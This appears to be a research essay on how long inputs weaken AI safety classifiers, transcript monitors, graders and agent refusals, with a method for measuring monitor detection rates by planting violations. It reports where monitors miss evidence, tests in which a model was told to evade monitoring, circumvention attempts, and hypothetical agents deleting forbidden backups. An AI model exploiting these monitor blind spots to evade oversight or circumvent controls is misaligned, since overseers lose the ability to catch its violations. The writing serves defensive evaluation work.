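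Checking a long input in chunks can cause many false alarms, and the F1 score can obscure how many. On inputs of 32,768 words, fixed chunks of 64 words gave an F1 score of 76% and chunks of 512 words gave 78%, but the small chunks caused false alarms on 75% of safe inputs and the large ones on 35%. False alarms lower F1 so little here because 58% of the test inputs are unsafe. In ordinary traffic, where unsafe inputs are rare, most alarms would be false at either rate.

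Some false alarms occur because a chunk is checked without the context that makes it acceptable. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that repeats known cyberattack methods to explain how to defend against them. A checker that sees only the methods would reasonably flag them as unsafe. Checking chunks separately can also miss a danger if two parts look harmless on their own but are dangerous together.

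### Monitors and graders

A monitor reads the transcript of another model's work and flags harmful or unauthorised actions. Agent transcripts can be very long, so the classifier results are a reason to worry about monitors. But a monitor's task is usually more specific than deciding whether anything in a text is unsafe.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested monitors on one such task. An assistant serves several customers from the same system, and the monitor must decide whether an answer contains another customer's data. If the assistant states a plausible delivery address, nothing in the transcript shows whose address it is. Xu made this exact by drawing two values at random from the same list and tossing a coin to decide which one belonged to the customer. Any monitor that sees only one transcript then faces the limit

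$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean answers approved. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of clean transcripts (*P*₀) differs from that of leaking ones (*P*₁). It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In this test the distance is 0, so no monitor can beat 50% balanced accuracy, and the monitors scored about 50% at every length from 2 to 64 turns.

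Length affected accuracy once the monitors had enough information. Xu gave them a second run of the same request, with only the other customers' data changed, and told them to block the answer if the stated value differed between the runs. Average accuracy rose to 90% on single-exchange transcripts and 86% on 16-turn transcripts. But two of the seven monitors, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns and ended barely better than chance. The other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points.

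The two monitors that failed had been nearly perfect on short transcripts, so a developer could not have predicted the failure from short tests. The failure is consistent with a retrieval problem, since the monitor has to find one value in the middle of each transcript and compare the two values. However, the transcripts were synthetic, and the tool calls around the value were simple filler. A real transcript would contain more competing details.

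Other results in the paper suggest that length does not explain every missed sign of harm. In an easier version of the test, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in answer to a question about an address. Nine monitors averaged only 61%, even though the transcripts were just two lines long. Xu tested seven of them with and without an added sentence telling them to check whether the value fitted the question, and the sentence raised their average from 59% to 84%.

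Giving a monitor more history doesn't necessarily help either. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread an attack over several code changes. Monitors that only read more of the accumulated history still missed many attacks. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes did much better, and adding it to a group of monitors cut the share of undetected gradual attacks from 93% to 47%.

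Graders, the models that score answers in a safety evaluation, face a similar problem when an answer depends on a long document. Lu and colleagues compared graders on 500 answers from a benchmark whose documents average about 5,400 words. GPT-4o mini was right in 86.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 83.6%. Accuracy reached 92.0% with three GPT-4o mini instances, where one listed the risks in the request, one summarised the document with the request in mind, and one gave the verdict. Without the summary, accuracy was slightly lower, at 89.6%, but a summary can also leave out the sentence that matters. The study doesn't break these accuracies down by length.

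### How the model under test behaves

A safety evaluation also has to consider that the tested model's behaviour may change with input length for reasons unrelated to missed details.

Lu and colleagues' benchmark contains 1,543 harmful requests, each paired with a long document on a related subject. They tested 16 models from 2024 on each request alone, then with the request placed before the document and after it. With the document, a model passed only if it answered safely with the request in both positions. All 16 models scored 12 to 61 points lower with the document.

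Part of this drop comes from the scoring. A model that gives a safe answer 90% of the time would pass two independent tries only 81% of the time, even if the document had no effect. The last column shows that calculation for six of the models.

| Model | Request alone (% safe) | With document (% safe both times) | Two independent tries at the first rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
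| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2 | 31.3 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 12.3 | 15.7 |

The stricter scoring could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral-7B, but it can't explain the drop for Llama-3.1-8B. Two answers from the same model to the same request are probably not independent, so the document's real effect is likely somewhat larger than the gap between the last two columns.

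The subject of the document mattered at least as much as its length. In a smaller test with four models, related documents led to less safe answers than unrelated documents or random words of the same length. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with only 500 words of closely related text, then hardly changed when Lu and colleagues added more. The two Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew. A related document may give the model material for a harmful answer, or make the request look like ordinary work on a text, and either could happen without the model losing anything from the input.

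Another paper with the main title *LongSafety*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), presents LongSafetyBench, which distinguishes noticing harm from responding safely. Its multiple-choice questions have inputs that average about 42,000 tokens. Typically, a question has one option for each of four outcomes: the model misunderstood the task, failed to find the relevant information, noticed the danger but answered unsafely, or answered safely.

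The six small models tested at 32,000 tokens detected the harmful content in 56% to 73% of cases but answered safely in only 37% to 51%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, detected it in 68.5% of cases and answered safely in 36.7%. Better retrieval would fix the fairly frequent cases where these models missed the harmful content, but not the many cases where they detected it and still gave the unsafe answer.

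The share of safe answers changed little at greater lengths. Between the 32,000-token and 128,000-token settings, it rose by 6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, fell by 5 for Llama-3.2-3B and moved by less than 2 for the other models. This is weak evidence that length is harmless. At the 32,000-token setting, Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any input over that length. If they shortened inputs the same way at the other settings, most inputs were probably already complete at 64,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 128,000 added little text.

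Huang and colleagues also trained models on examples of safe answers to long inputs. In one comparison, these examples raised the share of safe answers from 51% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 43% to 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. The same examples without their long texts, mixed with general long-input training, raised it to 59% and 50%. Short safety examples therefore gave more than half of the improvement, a less absolute result than the paper's conclusion that training on them can't replace training on long ones.

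### Refusals and early instructions in agents

Agents face a further difficulty because their instructions often come first, and everything they read afterwards pushes those instructions further back. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require several tool calls, and on harmless versions of those tasks. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description.

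With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of harmful tasks at first and far fewer at 200,000 tokens. The paper's abstract gives the final rate as about 10%, but its main text reports that the rate halved. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the input approached the model's limit, then rose sharply.

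Neither the rise nor the fall in refusals is easy to interpret as a change in safety. Grok 4 Fast's success on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so when it stopped refusing, it could no longer do the work either. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its new refusals. Counting only refusals would make GPT-4.1-nano look safer on long inputs, where it was less capable. Some agents also refused only after starting the task, when they might already have gathered information or called a tool.

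GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast got worse faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before, which is some evidence that agents lose track of instructions when they have to look back across a long input to find them. Here the early instruction was the harmful task itself, so forgetting it made the agent less dangerous. Losing track of a safety rule in the same way, such as an instruction never to delete files without asking, would make an agent more dangerous, but the experiment did not test such rules.

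The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction, slightly worse with related Wikipedia articles, worse again with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. An agent's real history contains many old subtasks, so it may resemble the task descriptions more than the fiction.

### Does the attention design matter?

None of these studies compares a hybrid with a matched full-attention model on a safety task, so there is only indirect evidence on whether hybrid classifiers, monitors or agents fail more often on long inputs.

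In *LongGuard*, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which is built from a sliding-window hybrid, held up best, flagging 68.9% of unsafe inputs at 32,768 words. PolyGuard, the best of the six classifiers with confirmed full attention, flagged 50.3%. But NemotronReasoning and ShieldGemma, both built from Gemma models, the other sliding-window family that Sun mentions, fell to 14.6% and zero. If all three are hybrids, hybrids include both the best and the worst classifier in the table, and knowing that a classifier is a hybrid is little help in predicting its performance. Size and training could easily matter more. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is the largest of the 13 models, and ShieldGemma missed more than half of the unsafe passages even at 256 words.

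*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests kNNGuard, a safety check that needs no training, on two hybrid-attention models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. The check compares the model's internal representation of the last token at nine layers with those of 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable example texts, then rates the input by a vote among the 13 most similar examples. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the check rates a random unsafe text as riskier than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

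On harmful content, the average score for the two models fell from 0.742 on texts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on texts of more than 1,000. Ronchetti recovered the loss without changing either model. Comparing longer texts with longer examples raised the score to 0.722. Also reading the representation at every 256th token, and averaging the two highest risk scores, raised it to 0.828, above the original score on short texts. The information was evidently still in the model, and the check had been reading it in the wrong way. The test was fairly easy, though, because the harmful subject usually ran through the whole text and could be detected in separate chunks from the beginning, middle and end.

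A second task, deciding whether an answer agreed with a passage, depends more on details because a single sentence can settle it. The average score fell from 0.994 on short inputs to 0.556 on long ones. With longer examples, it recovered to 0.853 on inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, but only to 0.607 on longer inputs. Some of the original fall may come from the data, because Ronchetti drew the short examples from one dataset and the inputs from several. He attributes the remaining weakness on long passages to compressing a whole document into the representation of its last token, which would affect a full-attention model too. The linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5-4B or the sliding windows in Gemma could also contribute, but the experiment has no full-attention model to separate these causes.

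## How should a safety evaluation of long inputs account for missed details?

A safety evaluation of long inputs should measure how often its readers miss details, because "no violation found" can mean either that there was no violation or that the reader overlooked it. A failed test of a dangerous ability is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a model fails to plan an attack on a computer network described in 500 pages of documentation. It may be incapable of planning the attack, or it may have missed the page that lists an unpatched server. In the second case, the model could plan the attack if someone gave it that page.

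### Which model missed the detail?

A long evaluation usually involves at least two models that can miss details: the model under test, and the grader or monitor that reads its transcript.

| Which model misses what | What the evaluator sees | Tempting wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model under test misses a page that a dangerous task depends on | The model fails the task | It lacks the ability |
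| The model under test misses a planted chance to misbehave | Good behaviour | It resisted temptation |
| The model under test misses a safety rule from early in the input | A broken rule | It disregards rules it has read |
| The grader misses a harmful action | No violation | The model behaved safely |
| The grader misses the user's permission for an action | A violation | The model acted without authority |

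Three of these mistakes make the model look safer than it is and two make it look less safe, so an evaluator can't count on them to cancel out.

An evaluator can check whether the model under test or the grader missed a detail by shortening the input of one model at a time. If the model under test fails with all 500 pages but succeeds with only the five relevant ones, it can do the task. If the grader passes a whole transcript but flags the ten relevant lines when it sees them on their own, it missed them in the full transcript. Asking the model afterwards whether it saw a safety rule gives weaker evidence, because the question supplies a cue that the model didn't have during the task.

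Agent transcripts can be far too long for such checks by hand. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software for reading them, developed at the UK AI Security Institute with Meridian Labs. In its example, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent wrote a machine-learning paper in a run that produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work delegated to 79 sub-agents. A grader that read only the main agent's part would see about a ninth of the text. The agent's context also filled up eight times, and each time compaction replaced the history with a summary. When such an agent breaks an early instruction, that instruction may no longer have been in its input.

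### The detection formula

For one piece of evidence, the chance that a grader detects a violation is

$$P(\text{detection}) = r \times j$$

where *r* is the chance that it retrieves the evidence and *j* is the chance that it judges the evidence correctly once retrieved. With *j* at 0.90, retrieval of 0.95 gives a detection rate of 0.86, and retrieval of 0.60 gives 0.54. Better judgement can't make up for poor retrieval. Even a grader with perfect judgement would detect only 60% of violations if it retrieved 60% of the evidence.

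Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain a violation and the grader raises no false alarms. With a detection rate of 0.86, it clears 914 transcripts, of which 14 (1.5%) contain a violation. With a detection rate of 0.54, it clears 946, of which 46 (4.9%) contain one. The same verdict is therefore much weaker evidence that a transcript has no violation when the detection rate is lower.

A grader can detect many violations only by combining several details. Suppose a user forbids an agent to delete backups, a later message mentions which folder holds them, a script gives that folder a short name, and 100,000 tokens later a command deletes whatever has that name. The grader needs all four details. If it retrieves each with probability 0.95 and the misses are independent, it retrieves all four with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.81. At 0.90 per detail, the probability is 0.66. Multiplying by *j* = 0.90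 reduces these to 0.73 and 0.59.

The misses probably aren't independent, since a grader that overlooks one detail in a transcript may be more likely to overlook the others. However the misses are related, the chance of retrieving all four details must lie between 0.80 and 0.95 in the first case and between 0.60 and 0.90 in the second. The figures that assume independence are near the bottom of these ranges, so they are fairly cautious estimates. If any one of four details would be enough to reveal the violation, the chance of finding enough evidence is much higher. With independent misses, even a retrieval rate of 0.60 would give a 97% chance of finding at least one detail.

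The formula also needs a correction for lucky alarms. A grader may flag a transcript without having found the violation, so the share of violating transcripts it flags is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = r j + (1 - r) f$$

where *f* is the chance of an alarm when it has not retrieved the evidence. The hiding experiment in *LongGuard* provides all three numbers needed to solve for *r*. The six classifiers flagged 47.8% of long unsafe inputs, 70.2% when they could see only the unsafe passage, and 24.0% when they could see only filler. Dividing 47.8 by 70.2 suggests a retrieval rate of 0.68, but the corrected estimate is

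$$r = \frac{0.478 - 0.240}{0.702 - 0.240} = 0.52$$

This figure is rough because it treats retrieval as all or nothing, while the attention in these classifiers faded gradually. But it shows how much alarms that are correct by chance can inflate an estimate of retrieval.

The same reasoning can be used to correct a measured violation rate. If a grader flags a share *a* of all transcripts, a share *d* of transcripts with violations and a share *f* of clean transcripts, the true violation rate is (*a* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). Suppose a grader flags 5% of all transcripts and 1% of clean ones. The true rate is 4.7% if it flags 86% of transcripts with violations, and 7.5% if it flags 54% of them.

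Comparisons between models need this correction too, because one model's violations may be harder to detect than another's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, so the flag count alone can't show whether Astra behaved better or was caught less often. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models committed violations at the same rate. The real difference in detection may be much smaller in ordinary work, because the evidence that Astra is harder to monitor comes largely from tests that told it to evade monitoring. Astra also did better than Sol in other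 alignment tests, which suggests that its behaviour may have improved.

### A test procedure

The evaluator can measure *r*, *j* and *f* by planting known violations in transcripts. The steps below are written for a grader, but most also apply to the model under test.

1. Run every item in a short version, with only the evidence and the context needed to judge it, and in a long version of the length expected in use. The short version estimates *j*. Include short harmless excerpts as well, or the grader may learn that every excerpt is suspicious.
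2. Include clean inputs at every length, so that a grader can't pass by flagging everything. Some should be near misses, such as a deletion that the user had approved.
3. Vary the length, the depth of the evidence, its wording and the number of details the grader must combine. Look at each setting before averaging.
4. Plant evidence that resembles the real thing. A forbidden command should sit among hundreds of ordinary commands, since a sentence about a magic number in an essay is much easier to find.
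5. Test the exact checkpoint, with the same numerical precision, reasoning effort, prompt and context management as in real use.
6. Repeat the test after fine-tuning, conversion, quantisation or a change of version.

A program should check the clean inputs, because filler can contain evidence by accident. When Xu built long synthetic transcripts to test monitors for data leaks, an automatic check found two filler strings that included values from the test's own lists. A monitor that reacted to either string would have appeared to make a mistake.

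Averaging over several monitors can be as misleading as averaging over lengths. The mean accuracy of Xu's seven monitors fell smoothly as transcripts grew, but no single monitor followed that pattern. Two monitors collapsed, and they accounted for the whole decline. Someone who chose a monitor based on the mean curve would have expected a mild decline and might have picked one that collapsed.

A monitor that detects one kind of violation well may not detect another, even in short transcripts. On data leaks, GPT-4o mini scored in the high nineties once it had a second run and the comparison rule. Xu then applied the same method to sycophancy, where a model changes its verdict on a claim to suit the user's opinion. The monitors saw two runs in which the user held opposite opinions. GPT-4o mini scored 50%, the same as guessing, and the seven monitors ranged from 50% to 100%. So a grader that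 reliably finds planted data leaks still needs a separate test for other violations, such as unauthorised deletions.

The exact set-up matters because a published score often comes from a different one. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports the highest scores its models reached at any level of reasoning effort. It ran them in a research environment or through its API, and warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. An operator who runs a monitor at low effort to save money can't assume it will reach the published score.

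The sixth step matters because a change made for another purpose can damage retrieval. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on reasoning cut HypeNet-9B's score on one needle test from 67.2% to 9.4%. The procedure is the same whether or not the grader is a hybrid. The attention design only affects which settings deserve the most trials. For a hybrid made by conversion, these would be inputs with several similar passages.

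### How many trials are enough?

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 trials without a miss, the miss rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is no higher than 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, or 473 if there is one miss. Showing that it is no higher than 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a miss.

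Xu does this calculation for a version of the leak test in which monitors made no errors on 80 trials per class. He reports a lower bound of 95.5% alongside the 100% accuracy. He uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter than the formula above, which would give 96.3%. The 95.5% bound may still be slightly too high, because the 80 trials were two random draws from each of 40 scenarios, and two draws from the same scenario are probably not fully independent.

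If a grader misses violations, an evaluation can only set a weaker upper bound on how often the tested model commits them. Suppose a grader reads 100 transcripts and finds no violations. The true violation rate could be up to 3% if the grader catches every violation, but up to 5.5% if it catches only 54% of them.

A reported rate of zero means little without the number of trials. On an internal benchmark of attempts at circumvention, OpenAI lists 0.00% for Astra and 0.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without giving a trial count alongside them. A model with Sol's rate would have at least a 5% chance of making no attempts in a test of 1,031 trials or fewer. OpenAI may well have run more than that, but the two percentages alone don't show whether Astra attempts circumvention less often.

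Comparing retrieval at two input lengths also takes many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, an evaluator needs a separate set of about 435 items at each length. Using the same items at both lengths usually reduces this number, because differences in item difficulty no longer affect the comparison.

Bounding the miss rate separately for every combination of length, depth and wording is expensive. Four lengths, five depths and three wordings make 60 combinations, and 299 trials for each make 17,940 runs. At an average of 250,000 tokens per run, that is about 4.5 billion tokens, or about $45,000 at OpenAI's standard price for Astra of $10 per million input tokens. Reusing saved computation for the same filler would cost less, but trials that share filler are less independent. A cheaper plan is to run 299 trials at the length used in practice and choose the depth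 and wording at random. This bounds the average miss rate, but not the rate at the worst depth.

Evaluators can rarely repeat whole agent runs hundreds of times. Pilditch and colleagues list the small number of feasible repetitions among the main obstacles to understanding long evaluations. Testing the grader takes far fewer resources, because evaluators can reuse one saved transcript and plant a different violation in each trial. Hundreds of trials on one transcript would provide little evidence about a run with a very different structure, so it is better to spread the trials over several transcripts.

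### What chunking costs

Chunking improves retrieval, but every chunk is another opportunity for a false alarm. An input of 512,000 tokens makes 64 chunks of 8,000 tokens. If each clean chunk has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} = 0.47$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 such inputs contain a violation and the checker catches nine of them. It also raises false alarms on about 470 of the 990 clean inputs, so only 2% of the inputs it flags contain a violation. To keep the chance of a false alarm on a whole input at 5%, the false-alarm rate per chunk would have to be 0.08%. The 13-million-token agent run would make about 1,600 chunks, so a 1% rate per chunk would give about 16 false alarms.

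Real false alarms are not independent, since some texts and some classifiers produce many of them. *LongGuard* reports that, with 64-word chunks, false alarms rose from 22% of safe inputs at 4 chunks to 31% at 16 and 75% at 512. If each chunk after the sixteenth had independently carried the same risk as the fifth to sixteenth chunks, the rate at 512 would have been above 99%. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the rate here, but 75% is still far too high for most uses.

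Chunking can also separate evidence that makes sense only together. A passage of 400 tokens has a 5% chance of being cut by a boundary between chunks of 8,000 tokens. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens keeps any passage up to that length whole in at least one chunk, but adds nine chunks. Overlap doesn't help with the deleted backups, where the rule and the deletion are 100,000 tokens apart. Checking every pair of chunks together would cover two distant details, but it would take 2,016 checks and 63 times as many tokens as the original input.

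A less compute-intensive way to combine distant evidence is to summarise each part and then judge the summaries together. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tests this on agents that operate a computer, where a single click or keystroke rarely looks harmful. Its monitors caught more malicious tasks from summaries than from the agent's step-by-step actions and written reasoning. The gain was larger for Claude 4 Sonnet than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measure counts only malicious tasks, so it doesn't show whether the summaries also caused more false alarms.

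Details can also be lost in summaries. A summariser working on the first chunk can't predict that a folder name will matter 100,000 tokens later. If each of the four details in the backup example independently has a 90% chance of surviving its summary, all four reach the final judge only 66% of the time. One partial remedy is to give every summariser the rules that the agent must follow, which indicate what kinds of detail to keep.

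### Second readers and search tools

A second reader can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. The table assumes that each check catches 86% of violations that fit inside one chunk, has a 1% false-alarm rate, and is independent of the others.

| Method for 512,000 tokens | Checks | Violations caught | Clean inputs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
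| 64 separate chunks | 64 | 86% | 47% |
| 73 chunks with 1,000 tokens of overlap | 73 | about 86%, with fewer passages cut in two | 52% |
| Two readers per chunk, alarm if either objects | 128 | 98% | 72% |
| Two readers per chunk, alarm only if both object | 128 | 74% | 0.6% |

The independence assumption overstates how much a second reader helps. Two copies of the same model will tend to miss the same clause, for instance because its wording is unlike the question's, and two different models may share this weakness. The two-reader rows are therefore best cases. If the readers made identical errors, both rows would match the result for one reader.

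Agreement between readers is also a poor substitute for knowing the right answer. Xu asked two leading models to check an early version of the leak test, in which nothing in a transcript was supposed to reveal whose data it contained. Both approved all 40 scenarios. A count then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared this way, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the transcript. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. Repairing the test overturned three of Xu's findings. In one, the score of monitors that had been given the correct value fell from 90% to 68%.

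Pilditch and colleagues make the same distinction in their software. It can measure stability by asking one model several times, or agreement by asking several models. Neither measure shows that a label is correct, which requires comparing it with a known answer, usually a human expert's. When a single model does the labelling, the software can send a verifier the labels with low confidence or low agreement, plus a random sample.

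The random checks matter most for catching missed details. When a reader overlooks a deletion, there is no reason to expect it to report low confidence, and if it overlooks the deletion every time, its repeated answers will agree. But finding rare misses takes many checks. If 1% of the passages marked clean contain a missed violation, a reviewer has to check 299 of them at random to have a 95% chance of finding one. If a run contains only one bad passage, checking a random tenth of the run has a 10% chance of finding it.

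Search tools avoid the problem of attention. A program that lists every deletion command in a transcript is no more likely to miss one when the transcript is long. Pilditch and colleagues' software includes such scanners, which extract recorded events such as operator messages and compactions without calling a language model. It also links each label and event to its place in the transcript, so a reviewer can read the original text instead of trusting a summary. Search works well for actions recorded in a fixed format, but less well for contracts, where a search for "terminate" won't find a clause saying that the supplier may withdraw forthwith.

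A model can also do the searching and make better guesses about synonyms. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can keep notes as its context fills up and search the earlier text for requirements or test results that the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this experimental feature because repeated summaries lose details. It should help most when the model knows that something is missing, since an agent that has forgotten a rule about backups may not think to search for it.

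One reasonable way to combine these methods is to search mechanically for the actions that matter, then have a model read each one together with the rules and the user's permissions. The search reliably finds the deletion, and the short input makes it easier to judge. This arrangement still needs a general reader to look for violations that nobody thought to search for.

### What developers and institutes report

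OpenAI reports results for Astra on an eight-needle version of MRCR, a test in which a model must return one of several nearly identical items. Astra scored 100.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to one million. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% at those lengths. Because the test has built-in distractors, these results make it implausible that the best current models generally lose details in inputs this long. But the table doesn't include the number of trials or break down the scores by depth, and the requests in MRCR are much more uniform than the evidence in an agent's transcript.

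Anthropic includes a long-context section in a system card, covering MRCR and GraphWalks. GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links through a graph written out in the input. The section is in the capabilities chapter, which is a natural place for it, but readers have to work out for themselves what it implies about how far to trust a safety result on long transcripts.

Scores for the same model can differ widely between sources. For Claude Opus 4.6 on MRCR at one million tokens, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports 76%, the technology site All Things How reports 78.3%, and the comparison with DeepSeek-V4 used 92.9%. Different numbers of needles, reasoning budgets or versions of the test could explain the spread. An evaluator who used the highest score as *r* would be far more confident in a clean result than one who used the lowest.

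Retrieval can also get worse in a newer model. According to All Things How, which summarises Anthropic's system card, the eight-needle MRCR score fell from 91.9% for Opus 4.6 to 59.2% for Opus 4.7 at 256,000 tokens, and from 78.3% to 32.2% at one million. In the same upgrade, the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. A team that chose its monitor by coding ability would have upgraded and might have lost much of its retrieval accuracy without noticing. These figures are second-hand, and a lower MRCR score need not mean an equal loss in finding harmful actions. Still, a drop this large would justify repeating the grader's test before relying on the new version.

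Grader reliability is harder to judge from published results. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across system cards. On 22 September 2026, it revised Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations because the earlier runs were misconfigured. In an update two weeks earlier, it had added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. These disclosures are useful, but they don't include a value for *d*, the share of violations that the grader would catch.

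OpenAI describes monitoring full trajectories from internal use of Astra, including the model's written reasoning. This puts the evidence in the monitor's input but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will find it. The MRCR scores don't show whether it will, even if the monitor is the same model, because they measure how well a model finds an item described in the request. A monitor usually has to notice something that nobody has described.

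The most useful addition to these reports would be the grader's detection rate on planted violations at each transcript length, with the number of trials and the false-alarm rate on clean transcripts. Developers could publish these figures without revealing how their models work. Knowing the attention design, which the leading closed developers generally keep private, would help outsiders decide which weaknesses to test for. But it could not replace measuring the detection rate, because attention design predicts retrieval only loosely. A full-attention grader that detects 54% of planted violations would need the same correction as a hybrid with the same rate.
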